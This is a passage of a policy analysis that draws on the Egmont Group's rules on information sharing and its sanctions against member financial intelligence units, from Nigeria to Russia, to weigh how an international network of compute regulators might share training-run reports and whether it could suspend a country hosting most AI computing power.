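Finally, B's regulator may be legally required to disclose the report. A court could order the regulator to produce it in a lawsuit, or a journalist could request it under a freedom-of-information law. Under Principle 39, A's report gets only the protection that B gives to similar domestic reports. If B's law protects trade secrets in its own developers' filings, A's report should get the same protection. If it doesn't, A should think carefully before sending anything.

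FATF deals with legally required disclosure for bank supervisors but not for FIUs. Under CFATF's text of the note, a supervisor needs the sender's authorization before passing on foreign information unless it has a legal obligation to disclose it, in which case it should at least tell the sender promptly about the obligation. The Egmont Group's Principles contain no such exception, so an FIU under a court order must presumably disobey either the court or Egmont, and few would disobey the court. Compute regulators would do better to copy the supervisors' rule and require notice before the disclosure, so that the sender has time to object in court.

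### Agreeing on uses in advance

Several of these problems shrink if members agree on rules for the common cases before sharing any reports. Europol does something like this in SIENA, its network for exchanging messages. According to FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC, the authority that contributes information attaches a handling code. From the code, the recipient can see without writing back whether it may use the message in a court case, whether it may pass it on and how long it may keep it.

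A sender that is free to choose the code can always choose the strictest one, though. Compute regulators could avoid this by writing the defaults into their founding agreement and letting a sender depart from them only with a stated reason. FATF's rule for supervisors already accepts consent that the parties have given in advance in a memorandum. For the five recipients in the example, and for a public warning, the defaults might look like this:

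| Recipient | Default | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-testing institute | Allowed | For testing and risk assessment only |
| Export-control office | Ask the sender | Reply within five working days, with reasons for any refusal |
| Intelligence service | Not allowed | Unless the sender has approved it for that report |
| Parliament | Totals only | At least three countries' figures in each total |
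| Compute regulator of another member country | Allowed | The same limits apply to it |
| The public, in an emergency | Allowed | 48 hours' notice to the sender, and no details of the model's design |

The condition for parliament deals with the subtraction problem, since a reader who knows one of three figures can't work out the other two from the total. The default for other regulators would let C receive the total in the example without two rounds of letters. These defaults would also cover unrequested reports, which Egmont's presumption does not.

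Governments would argue most about the last row. If B alone decides what counts as an emergency, A may leave out of its reports the most alarming details, which are the ones that would justify a warning. If A has to agree, A regains its veto. Forty-eight hours' notice is a compromise that lets A argue with B or publish its own account first, but not stop the warning. Some countries would presumably share less under such a clause, and the members would have to judge whether the warnings were worth that loss.

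EU law offers two further ideas. The European Union's *Article 34 Consent to further dissemination of information exchanged between FIUs* (2024) keeps the consent rule but drops one of Egmont's grounds for refusal, disproportionate harm to a person, a company or the state. Dropping it would matter for AI, because a government that regards its AI industry as a strategic asset could cite harm to the state to refuse nearly any request. EU countries must also tell the European Commission by 10 July 2028 in which exceptional circumstances consent would violate fundamental principles of their law. The Commission will publish the list and must report a year later on whether the exceptions are justified. Compute regulators could publish a similar list, although they would have no equivalent of the Commission to review it.

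The same article drops the consent requirement for certain reports. A bank based in one EU country may serve customers in another without opening a branch there, and it files its suspicious transaction reports at home. If a report concerns the other country and has no link to the bank's home country, the home FIU passes it to the other country's FIU, which needs no consent to use it. Under the European Union's *Article 33 Use by FIUs of information exchanged between them* (2024), the home FIU can't attach conditions to such a report either.

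Cloud computing has a close parallel. An American company might report to Washington that a French customer was training a model at the company's data center in France. The United States would hold the report only because the company was based there, and would have little reason to control how France used it. Exempting such cases would remove a lot of correspondence about consent. The exemption wouldn't cover the split run, because A's chips give A an obvious interest.

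Advance agreement also requires domestic agencies to specify what they want before a request goes abroad. Argentina's FIU has judges and prosecutors state on an electronic form, among other things, whether they will use foreign information as intelligence or as evidence in court. The handbook reports that such forms have brought faster and more useful answers. An export-control office that had to fill in a similar form might find that it needed only the chip type, which A would be more likely to release than the whole report.

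None of this helps with the official who can't forget the sensitive figures, so the best remedy is for B never to see them. The practical guide by the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC encourages FIUs to consider secure multi-party computation, which lets several units analyse their data jointly without showing it to each other, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. Two compute regulators that already knew they were looking at the same customer could use such a method to learn whether its combined run exceeded 10^26 FLOP without seeing each other's numbers.

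That would answer one question well, but the institute in B also needs to know what kind of model it will test, and the export-control office needs to know which chips the developer used. Somebody in A would still have to decide whether to tell them.

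## What happens to Egmont members that break the rules?

Under the Egmont Group's procedure, a member that breaks the rules gets help first, then an action plan with deadlines, and is punished only if both fail. But several of the punishments that have become public came within weeks of a sudden event, such as a police raid or a president's speech.

Since 2017 Egmont has suspended the membership or cut the network access of at least five units. It has readmitted the units of Nigeria, the Vatican and Colombia, and expelled Afghanistan's. There is no public sign that it has readmitted Russia's. There may be others, because Egmont decides case by case whether to publicize a sanction.

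### How a case starts

Egmont adopted its Support and Compliance Process in 2014. The Egmont Group (2026) last updated it in June 2026, with more emphasis on support and a new way of sorting breaches by risk. Four kinds of event, called triggers, can start a case:

- One member files a formal complaint about another.
- A member reports a significant change to its legal powers, structure or operations.
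- A mutual evaluation gives a member's country weak ratings on matters that involve the FIU.
- A member fails to pay its dues, complete the group's two-yearly census or report a significant change.

Suppose the Belgian FIU passed Singapore's answer about the café to the office reviewing the café's alcohol licence, without Singapore's permission. Singapore's unit would first have to try to settle the matter directly, perhaps with Egmont's regional representatives as mediators. If that failed, it could send a complaint with supporting documents to the group's Executive Secretary, who should consider asking the Belgian unit for its account. This process starts only if Singapore's unit finds out and is willing to accuse a partner whose help it may soon need.

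The rule on significant changes doesn't depend on anyone catching a breach. If a government moved its compute regulator from the commerce ministry to the defence ministry, a rule like Egmont's would require the regulator to tell the group no more than seven working days after the move took effect, and ideally before. The regulator would also send translations of the new laws and a table comparing the old and new arrangements. Foreign regulators could then reconsider what they sent before any of it reached the wrong people.

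### Low, medium and high risk

Once a case has started, officials look up the requirement at issue in the Risk Allocation Tool, a table of 68 requirements from the charter and the Principles for Information Exchange. The table rates about 40 of them high, 17 medium and 10 low.

| Rating | Examples of requirements | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| High | Get consent before onward use; answer requests in good time; appoint the unit's head without political bias | An action plan |
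| Medium | State in a reply how the other unit may use it; give the unit enough staff and money; avoid mass mailings | Support, then an action plan if support fails or is unavailable |
| Low | Explain the reason for a request; ensure the integrity of staff | Support, and the case closes |

Some of the ratings are odd. The tool gives staff integrity a low rating, although according to its note, a lack of integrity lets outsiders compromise a unit's work. It also puts well over half of its requirements in the top category, though it is meant to separate serious breaches from minor ones. Compute regulators would also need different ratings. Egmont gives spontaneous disclosure a medium rating because it only encourages members to do it, but a compute regulator that failed to forward reports unasked could leave other regulators unaware of half of a split training run.

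Egmont uses the ratings to choose between two routes for each case. On the support route, its training bodies offer courses, mentors or other help, as far as their resources allow. Egmont formally closes a low-risk case as soon as it enters this route, whether or not the help works. In a medium-risk case, the member has to report back on what the support achieved. Egmont also uses the support route for every case based on a country's poor results in practice rather than on gaps in its laws.

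The compliance route is for high-risk breaches and for medium-risk ones that support didn't fix. An expert from Egmont's membership and compliance working group first checks whether the breach is real and whether the member has already reduced the risk in some other way. If the problem remains, the member drafts an action plan with concrete steps and dates. The working group must approve the plan, and one of its experts monitors progress.

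If the member refuses to act, can't commit to an acceptable plan or fails to carry it out on time, the case goes to the Egmont Committee, which advises the Heads of FIU. Only the Heads can impose a sanction. The Committee can also send them a case at any stage if the breach is serious, undisputed and particularly damaging to the group.

### Seven measures

The Heads can choose from seven listed measures, though the list isn't exhaustive.

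| Measure | Effect on the member |
|---|---|
| Warning | Must correct the breach immediately |
| Warning of suspension | Has one year to take concrete steps |
| Ban from meetings | Can attend only to defend itself |
| Ban from training | Can't attend sessions that Egmont organises or sponsors |
| Suspension of Secure Web accounts | Loses the network until it has dealt with the breach |
| Suspension | Loses the network and all Egmont activities, but still owes dues |
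| Removal | Ceases to be a member |

The first time a member breaks both the rules and an agreed action plan, it usually receives a warning of suspension. Promising a new plan is not enough to get the warning lifted. The Heads can extend the one-year deadline if the member has made substantial progress. They reserve removal for the worst cases, such as a long pattern of breaches by a member that shows no ability or will to change.

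A contested case could take almost two and a half years. The working group holds regular meetings each January and July. If Singapore complained in February 2027, the working group might discuss the expert's report that July and approve Belgium's action plan in January 2028. If Belgium had done nothing by July 2028, the Heads could issue a warning of suspension, and the year would run out in July 2029. Extra meetings could shorten this. The 70-day training run in the earlier example would have ended long before then, so compute regulators couldn't rely on a procedure like this to stop misuse of a report while the report still mattered.

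The firmest deadlines are for dues and paperwork. A member whose dues are 90 days late owes a 25 percent surcharge, and the Heads may consider removing it after 15 months. They may also consider removing a member that hasn't completed the census a year after its launch. A missed payment is easier to prove than a breach of confidentiality, which may explain why confidentiality complaints are handled more slowly, though the difference looks disproportionate.

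The Egmont Group revised its charter in 2025, and existing members have until 30 November 2028 to meet the revised provisions, which include detailed requirements on independence. Until then, Egmont won't review or punish a member under those provisions as long as the member is visibly working to meet them.

### The emergency power

Egmont can act much faster when information may be at risk. The charter lets the Chair cut a unit's access to the Secure Web, after consulting the Egmont Committee, if there is substantiated evidence that the unit poses a security threat. The Chair can also use emergency powers to protect the group's assets. In either case the Chair must report immediately to the Heads, who decide whether to confirm the action. The ordinary procedure continues in the meantime.

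Cutting a unit's access stops it from collecting new messages but doesn't recover the ones it has already read. Cutting access is much milder than suspension, since the unit remains a member and may still attend meetings. That makes it easier to use early, before anyone knows exactly what happened.

Compute regulators could copy this power almost unchanged, but they would need to decide what counts as a threat. A hacked mailbox is an obvious case. It's less clear whether a regulator becomes a threat when its government passes a law that lets the intelligence services read its files, even if no one has yet used the law.

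### How 186 members reach consensus

The Heads make these decisions by consensus, but the charter prevents a rule-breaker or one friendly government from blocking them on its own. It defines consensus as general agreement after "due consideration" of any formal and substantiated objection. The Chair decides whether an objection is substantiated, and a member can't block a decision if the Chair thinks its objection has been addressed.

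Suppose the Heads want to suspend a unit and three members object. One gives no reasons, so the Chair can rule that its objection is unsubstantiated. Another complains that the accused unit hasn't had a hearing, and the Heads give it one. The third says that the charter doesn't allow the suspension, and the Chair considers the legal explanation given in response sufficient. Egmont can then record a consensus, even if all three members still oppose the suspension.

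This gives the Chair a lot of influence. The charter rules out a veto by any single member, but it doesn't specify how many members must object to block a decision. The Heads can hear appeals against the Chair's decisions, but they do so at meetings the Chair runs, and they again decide by consensus. There is no public vote count, so outsiders can't tell whether a suspension had 180 supporters or 120.

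Requiring unanimity would be worse, since no country could be removed without its own consent. A small group of compute regulators might prefer an open vote in which the accused member has no vote and removal requires, say, a two-thirds majority. In a group of ten, a Chair who overruled three objections would be overriding nearly a third of the members, and those three might leave.

### The five known cases

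| Unit | What went wrong | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Doubts about confidentiality and independence | Suspension, July 2017 | Member again since September 2018 |
| Vatican | Police seized the unit's files | Secure Web access cut, November 2019 | Access restored in January 2020 |
| Afghanistan | The Taliban took power | Secure Web access cut, August 2021; later expelled | May reapply |
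| Russia | Other units lost trust after the invasion of Ukraine | Lesser measures, December 2022; suspension, October 2023 | No public sign of readmission |
| Colombia | The president disclosed foreign intelligence | Secure Web access cut, September 2024 | Access restored in October 2026 |

### Nigeria and the Vatican

Nigeria's FIU used to be part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, which investigates and prosecutes financial crime. Foreign units couldn't be sure that what they sent for analysis would stay with the analysts. At the July 2017 plenary, the heads of the member units suspended Nigeria's unit by consensus. The Egmont Group's statement said they did so because the unit had repeatedly failed to address concerns about the confidentiality of bank reports and foreign information, and because the legal basis for its independence from the commission was unclear. The suspension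 excluded the unit from all Egmont events and activities.

Nigeria passed a law in 2018 that made the unit independent of the commission, and Egmont lifted the suspension that September, about fourteen months after imposing it.

Critics have called the suspension draconian, and they have a point. The unit's analysts couldn't pass a law, and Nigerian investigators lost access to the network while they were trying to trace stolen public money abroad. A ban from every Egmont activity would also seem to rule out training that might have helped. Today Egmont could cut off only the unit's Secure Web accounts, which would protect foreign information without excluding the unit from everything else.

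But the official reasons refer to repeated failures, so the unit had presumably had earlier chances to fix the problem. After the suspension, Nigeria made exactly the reform Egmont wanted. The suspension may not have been the only cause, because Nigeria's Senate was feuding with the commission's leadership and had its own reasons to take the unit away from it. The suspension was harsh on the unit's staff, but it probably sped up a law they also needed. It didn't fix Nigeria's wider system against money laundering. According to Interfax (2025), FATF removed the country from its list for increased monitoring only in October 2025.

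The Vatican's case was similar but much shorter. On 1 October 2019, Vatican police investigating a property deal in London searched the FIU's offices and seized documents and devices. These could have contained information from foreign units, which had not agreed to share it with the police. Egmont cut the unit's access to the Secure Web on 13 November and restored it ten weeks later, after the unit and the Vatican's prosecutors agreed on how to handle the seized material.

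A Vatican prosecutor had authorised the search, and the police may have had good reasons for it. This made little difference to a foreign sender, because the prosecutor couldn't consent on the sender's behalf. Since November 2025 the charter has addressed part of the problem by requiring a unit inside a larger agency to have its own servers, and premises that only its staff can enter. Separate servers would have helped in Nigeria, but they wouldn't stop police with a warrant. The safeguard against a raid like the Vatican's has to be an agreement with prosecutors, preferably made in advance.

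### Colombia

In a televised speech in early September 2024, Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, read out confidential documents about the purchase of the Pegasus spyware. Israel had sent the documents to Colombia's FIU, according to Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026). The disclosure gave other units reason to worry that their own messages could be made public.

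Egmont responded within three weeks. On 23 September, *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia* (Franków-Jaśkiewicz, 2024) announced that the Heads had confirmed an emergency suspension of the unit's access to the Secure Web. The statement cited the unauthorised disclosure and stressed that units must be free from political interference. Colombia lost access to the network but kept its membership, although many readers will have taken the headline of Newsday's *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report* (2024) to mean otherwise.

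It is hard to say how far the unit was to blame. The president made the speech, but somebody must have supplied the documents, and Semana reported that an official in the presidency blamed an error by the unit. For Egmont's purposes, the unit's share of the blame hardly mattered, because a unit that can't keep a file from its president is as risky for the foreign units that send it information as one that hands files over carelessly.

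The unit agreed an action plan on data protection and confidentiality with Egmont. In July 2026, in the last weeks of Petro's government, the unit listed completion of the plan among the year's achievements in its report on its own work, *Informe de gestión 2026* (UIAF, 2026). Egmont restored the unit's access that October, 25 months after cutting it off. *Colombia podrá volver a compartir inteligencia financiera con otros países* (Morales, 2026) reports that the unit credits the plan for the decision, which its new director called a worldwide seal of guarantee for Colombia.

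A new president had taken office in August, so the timing fits two explanations, which could both be true. Egmont may have needed three months to check the completed plan, or its members may have been more comfortable restoring access once the person who had disclosed the documents was out of power.

It is also uncertain how well the unit could resist the next president. The director could at least cite a government decree, the Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026), which acknowledges in its preamble that Egmont's charter and principles bind the unit. But UIAF's report shows that none of the unit's 123 posts has the job security of a civil-service career, so an analyst who refused to hand over a foreign file might be risking dismissal.

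### Afghanistan

Afghanistan's FIU, FinTRACA, lost its access to the Secure Web because the country's government fell. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and by the end of the month the Chair had used the emergency power to cut the unit off. The members confirmed this on 31 August, according to the Egmont Group's *EG Chair Confirms Member Consensus on Expelling FinTRACA from EG Membership*.

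In October the Egmont Group asked a small team to find out whether Afghanistan's unit still existed and met Egmont's standards, and whether the laws under which it had joined in 2011 were still in force. The Taliban had not formally repealed those laws but weren't enforcing them. The Egmont Committee concluded that the unit had no legal basis and no protection against undue influence, and the heads of the member units expelled it by consensus. It may reapply if Afghanistan enforces laws against money laundering again and the unit meets all the membership requirements.

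Egmont cut off the Afghan unit because of the risk alone, without any accusation that its analysts had leaked anything. This was reasonable, since the new rulers might have used the unit's files to find their opponents' money. An action plan would have been pointless because the unit had no government willing to carry one out. Egmont took about two weeks to cut the unit off but did not start examining its legal position until October, which shows why the emergency power is separate from the ordinary procedure.

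### Russia

Egmont moved slowly only in the case of Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Heads agreed on six measures that December (Egmont Group, 2022). Rosfinmonitoring lost its leadership positions and could no longer host Egmont meetings, attend them in person or take part in projects. Egmont also ended an agreement under which Rosfinmonitoring supported the secretariat in kind, and postponed the unit's further in-kind contributions and its dues. None of the measures removed its access to the Secure Web.

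FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023. Egmont followed on 18 October, nearly eight months later and almost twenty months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2023), then Egmont's interim chair, said Rosfinmonitoring had severely eroded trust through its position on its government's actions and "the ways of communication it has chosen". Rosfinmonitoring's suspension would last as long as needed to protect Egmont's interests.

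TASS reported that Rosfinmonitoring called the decision purely political and said it had no legal basis and ignored the well-argued positions of many other units. Rosfinmonitoring had an obvious interest in saying this, but in the statement the Chair didn't accuse it of leaking information or refusing requests, or set any conditions that it could meet to return. Egmont gave Colombia an action plan, but Russia would have to regain the other members' trust, which would presumably take at least an end to the war. The 2026 risk tool now lists mutual trust as a high-risk requirement, so Egmont could more easily give a legal reason today.

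The opposite criticism is that Egmont acted too late. Ilze Znotina, a former head of Latvia's FIU, welcomed the suspension in an opinion column, *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*. Its headline describes Rosfinmonitoring's requests as "political" and aimed at opponents. If that is right, every month of delay gave Russia another chance to ask where its exiles kept their money. A column isn't proof, but the danger was plausible enough to justify restricting Russia's access early.

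Members could protect themselves without waiting for Egmont to act. AML Intelligence reported that many agencies had already stopped sharing data with Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's unit, by the time Egmont suspended it. The delay was therefore most dangerous where units still treated Russian requests as routine, and there is no public count of those units.

Egmont may also have been unable to move much faster. The State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units applies countermeasures against rosfinmonitoring* describes long debates before the members agreed even to the measures of December 2022. Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* reports that the suspension followed a drawn-out technical process in which the group warned Russian officials that suspension was possible. If many units objected, as Rosfinmonitoring claims,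 an attempt to suspend it in spring 2022 might well have failed.

The criticism that Egmont acted too late seems fair when applied to the Secure Web. Egmont could have tried to cut access while it argued about membership, as it had done with Afghanistan. But the emergency power requires substantiated evidence that the unit itself is a threat, and a war waged by the unit's government might not have met that test. Compute regulators could avoid the same argument by deciding in advance whether one member's armed attack on another is enough to stop the exchange of reports.

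### Which breaches has suspension corrected?

Sanctions seem to have worked when the problem was how a country protected its unit's files and independence, and its government could fix that domestically. Nigeria needed a law, the Vatican needed an agreement with prosecutors, and Colombia needed an action plan. Three cases are too few to show that the sanctions caused the reforms, but each reform addressed the breach that Egmont had named.

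This took between ten weeks and 25 months. The Vatican could fix its problem with an agreement between two of its own offices, while Nigeria had to get a bill through parliament. A compute regulator whose independence depended on a new law could be cut off for longer than it takes to train several generations of models.

In cases of war or government collapse, the Egmont Group cut access to protect the other members' information. Its sanctions have not ended a war or restored a unit whose government collapsed, and that was never a realistic aim.

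Some kinds of breach have led to no known suspension. The risk tool rates timely answers as a high-risk requirement, and evaluators have found units in Egmont's Europe II region that took months to reply, yet no public case concerns slow or unhelpful answers. A unit that always answers late can blame a bank, a court or a lack of staff, whereas a leak is a single event that everybody can see. This gap would be serious for compute regulators, because the easiest way to undermine an exchange of training-run reports would be to join it, keep other members' information confidential and send very little.

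Egmont has also received allegations that some FIUs used their powers at home to restrict or coerce civil society groups that criticised the government. It responded with a general statement that it takes the allegations seriously and opposes any such abuse. Members may have dealt with individual units in private, but none of the five public cases was officially about such abuse.

### Can suspended units still exchange information?

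A suspended unit can still exchange information bilaterally with willing partners, because none of the seven measures forbids other members from dealing with it and the Principles let members use other secure channels. After a leak, though, many members would probably refuse to send it anything, whatever the channel.

Colombia's unit, UIAF, provides the best evidence. In the first half of 2026, while it had no access to the Secure Web, it held three working meetings with the FBI on particular cases, according to its report. It also met Cuban embassy staff to share information about a request from Cuba's FIU. Of these meetings, only the Cuban one dealt with a request from another country's FIU, because the FBI is a police agency. UIAF also held a session with Mexico's FIU that June, but its purpose was to exchange good practice on data analysis and AI. Because Colombia was still a member,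 UIAF staff were also able to attend Egmont's working-group meetings in Tanzania.

Meetings are a poor substitute for a network, though, because an average Egmont member sends more than a hundred requests a year, and few units could handle that many through embassies. The report lists meetings but not every letter, so Colombia may have exchanged more information than it shows. Still, Morales writes that the unit can now "fully" resume exchange with its foreign counterparts, which implies that exchange had been limited until then.

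Russia suggested it would lose a good deal too. Antonov (2023), in *Ambassador Anatoly Antonov's answer to a media question*, said that Rosfinmonitoring would have to pause a number of international investigations and that the United States would suffer as well. Antonov was Russia's ambassador in Washington and wanted the decision to look damaging. But Rosfinmonitoring would not have needed to pause anything if bilateral channels had been an adequate replacement.

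Losing the network might matter less to a compute regulator than to an FIU. FIUs depend on the Secure Web partly because they have so many questions to ask, whereas a compute regulator might have only a few a month. A suspended regulator with one or two sympathetic partners could send them those questions through an embassy with little inconvenience.

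## Could compute regulators suspend a country that hosts much of the world's computing power?

Compute regulators could give themselves the power to suspend such a country, but if they used it, they would probably lose more information than the country did. The United States hosts roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. If the other members stopped exchanging reports with it, they would no longer receive reports on most large training runs, while American officials would lose only the reports on runs that use the remaining quarter. Suspension could still be worthwhile if a country leaked reports, because the other members would stop sending it new ones.

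### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The October 2026 estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but relies more on weaker chips.

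That leaves about 18 percent of the computing power for everyone else. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one American site, the Amazon and Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. So the EU and South Korea, which come closest to having reports to exchange, host very little of the computing power those reports would cover.

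Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Other American companies own chips too, so the total American share is higher. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

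The Chinese figures are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Customs records can easily miss smuggled chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

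An older method, which adds up known clusters, gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15 percent in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* (2025) that their list of clusters covers only 10–20 percent of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

None of these errors looks big enough to bring the American share below half. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if all 1.6 million smuggled units in the highest estimate had been wrongly counted as American, counting them as Chinese instead would lower the American share by 8 percentage points, to 64 percent.

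### What each side would lose

Suppose that every member shares all its reports, and that each country's share of the reports equals its share of computing power. If a country with share *s* is suspended, the remaining members lose access to a fraction *s* of the reports, while the suspended country keeps only its own and loses the other 1 − *s*.

| Suspended country | The others lose (*s*) | It loses (1 − *s*) | Its loss ÷ theirs |
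|---|---|---|---|
| One of 186 equal members | 0.5% | 99.5% | 185 |
| A small host | 1% | 99% | 99 |
| China | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| United States | 72% | 28% | 0.4 |
| United States, at its share of new capacity in early 2026 | 78% | 22% | 0.3 |

The first row is a simplified Egmont Group. Real FIUs differ a lot in size, but one would need to hold more than half the world's reports before suspending it hurt the others more than it hurt that FIU. In computing, the United States is already well past that share, but China is not, so the threat of suspension could still have some influence on China. If both countries left, the remaining members would see about 18 percent of the world's computing power.

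If the United States were suspended, neither side could measure the full size of a training run split between American sites and sites in the remaining member countries. Suppose a run has two parts, each equally likely to be on any chip in the world. There is a 52 percent chance (0.72²) that both parts are in the United States, where only American officials can see them, and an 8 percent chance (0.28²) that the remaining members can see both. In the other 40 percent of cases, each side sees only one part and nobody can add up the total. Developers don't choose sites at random, so these figures are only illustrative.

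Capacity is also only a rough stand-in for training runs. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve users, according to Epoch AI. Reports of very large runs would probably be even more concentrated than chips. In Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI's list of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The chart sorts models by the countries associated with them, which may differ from where the chips are. Still, a network without those two countries might have very few large runs to report.

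Members could recover some of the lost information in other ways. If developers' own notices to the AI Office covered half of what happens in American data centers, the EU would lose information on 36 percent of computing capacity instead of 72 percent. American officials could question American companies about their data centers abroad. If those companies owned half of all foreign capacity, the United States would lose information on 14 percent instead of 28 percent.

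Whether the network could suspend the United States also depends partly on which country providers report to. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, point out that a government's options depend partly on whether a company has its head office in the country or only operates there, and that neither connection alone establishes government control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that the users may be somewhere else again, because they can rent the machines remotely. If providers report to the country where the chips are, the other members can still see an American company's data center in Ireland after they suspend the United States. They lose sight of it if providers report only to the country of their head office. A network that wanted to be able to suspend the United States should therefore require providers to report to the country where the chips are.

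Reports also differ in value. Officials in Washington may care more about one Chinese run than about twenty in Europe. If China belonged to the network, losing access could hurt the United States more than one would expect from the 28 percent figure, although US intelligence services would presumably watch the largest Chinese data centers anyway.

### Leaking another member's report

Suppose a compute regulator passes a foreign report to one of its country's AI companies. The other regulators can respond by no longer sending it reports. This suits the breach well because it prevents the regulator from misusing new reports, even if it never reforms.

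It also works against a dominant host, which has less foreign information to leak. A small host with 1 percent of capacity would receive reports on the other 99 percent, while the United States would receive reports on 28 percent. But most of the reports in the network would be American, so the United States would have the most to fear from leaks elsewhere. It might well support a strict rule on leaks in the founding agreement, even though the rule could later apply to its own regulator.

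If the other regulators cut off the American one, it may retaliate by no longer sending its own reports. They would then have protected their 28 percent of the reports but lost the other 72 percent. A government worried mainly about its companies' trade secrets might accept that, but one that joined to get early warning of dangerous models probably wouldn't.

### Failing to report one's own runs

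If the United States forwarded reports on only half of its capacity, the other countries could still see their own 28 percent and another 36 percent, or 64 percent in total. Suspending it for withholding the rest would cut off the reports they were still getting and leave them with only their own 28 percent.

Suspension can't compel the missing reports either. They are in the files of the American regulator or of American companies, and no foreign official has the power to collect them. The most that suspension can do is make silence more expensive. Say that seeing one percentage point of foreign capacity is worth *v* to the host, and revealing one point of its own costs it *c*. If the alternative to full reporting is suspension, full reporting pays only when

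(1 − *s*) × *v* > *s* × *c*, or *v* ÷ *c* > *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A host with 1 percent of capacity should report even if it values seeing a foreign run only about a hundredth as much as keeping a domestic run of the same size secret. For China, a ninth is enough. The United States would have to value seeing the foreign run 2.6 times as much as keeping its own run secret, or 3.5 times as much if its share of capacity reached 78 percent. A government that regards its AI developers as a strategic asset may value seeing foreign runs much less than that.

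Outsiders might at least notice that something was missing. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But outsiders can't tell from an estimate of a site's capacity whether a large training run is under way there.

A regulator may also have no reports to share because its country's law doesn't require any, as in the United States today. The Egmont Group's *Support and Compliance Process* (2026) treats the equivalent problem as serious, giving a high risk rating to the requirements that banks report suspicions and that the FIU receive those reports. The group also intends to hold candidates to the same standards as members. A compute group that copied this strictly would have to keep the United States out until Congress passed a reporting law, and so would start without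 most of the world's computing power. Admitting the country on condition that it pass such a law by an agreed date would be more sensible, though it might miss the date.

### Lacking an independent regulator

The Egmont Group accepts an FIU that is part of a larger authority if safeguards preserve the unit's autonomy. It does not allow "influence or interference", meaning that outsiders can determine or significantly influence a specific course of action or take specific decisions for the unit. By that test, a compute regulator could be part of a commerce ministry, provided the minister had no say over individual reports.

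Cutting off a regulator's access is a good remedy when the minister can order it to hand over foreign reports, as it is after a leak. It is a poor remedy when the minister can make the regulator hold back a report about a favored company, because the other regulators would lose the reports it still sends. They would do better to keep accepting those reports and treat them as unconfirmed. Nigeria's case suggests that suspension can prompt a law on independence, but Nigeria's investigators badly needed help from abroad. The legislature of a country that hosts much of the world's computing power would feel much less pressure.

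### Milder measures

A financial intelligence unit that loses access to the Egmont Secure Web can no longer send or receive messages through it. Compute regulators could build a network that let a suspended regulator keep sending reports but receive none, or receive only FLOP totals without details of the model's design.

A one-way cut-off of the United States would be ideal for the other countries if Washington tolerated it, because they would protect their own reports and still see everything. Washington surely wouldn't accept such a one-sided arrangement for years, but it might for a month while its regulator investigated a leak. That would be more likely if American law required providers to send copies directly to the countries concerned and stopping the copies took a deliberate decision.

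Even if a member were too important to suspend, an emergency cut-off like the one Egmont's Chair can order would protect other members' reports, and nobody would have to accuse that member's government of anything.

### Incentives from outside the network

If withholding information is too weak a threat, the members could make other benefits depend on good standing, most obviously access to chips. The US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The US could make such licences conditional on China reporting its large training runs. China would have reason to take this seriously, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in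 2026.

But the United States controls those licences, so they can't be used against it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes stronger controls that would use chip licensing to block unauthorised runs before they started. These would also be largely unusable against the United States, because American companies design many of the chips. Taiwan packages the chips, so it could in principle put pressure on the United States. Egmont's rules offer a way to include Taiwan, because an FIU's membership doesn't depend on whether other countries recognise its jurisdiction. But Taiwan would be very unlikely to threaten its largest customers over a missing report, and China would probably object to its joining.

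Data center sites may be a more realistic incentive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. Members could offer fast permits and grid connections to companies whose home country reported its training runs. An American company that wanted to build in Finland or Canada would then have a reason to lobby Washington to report.

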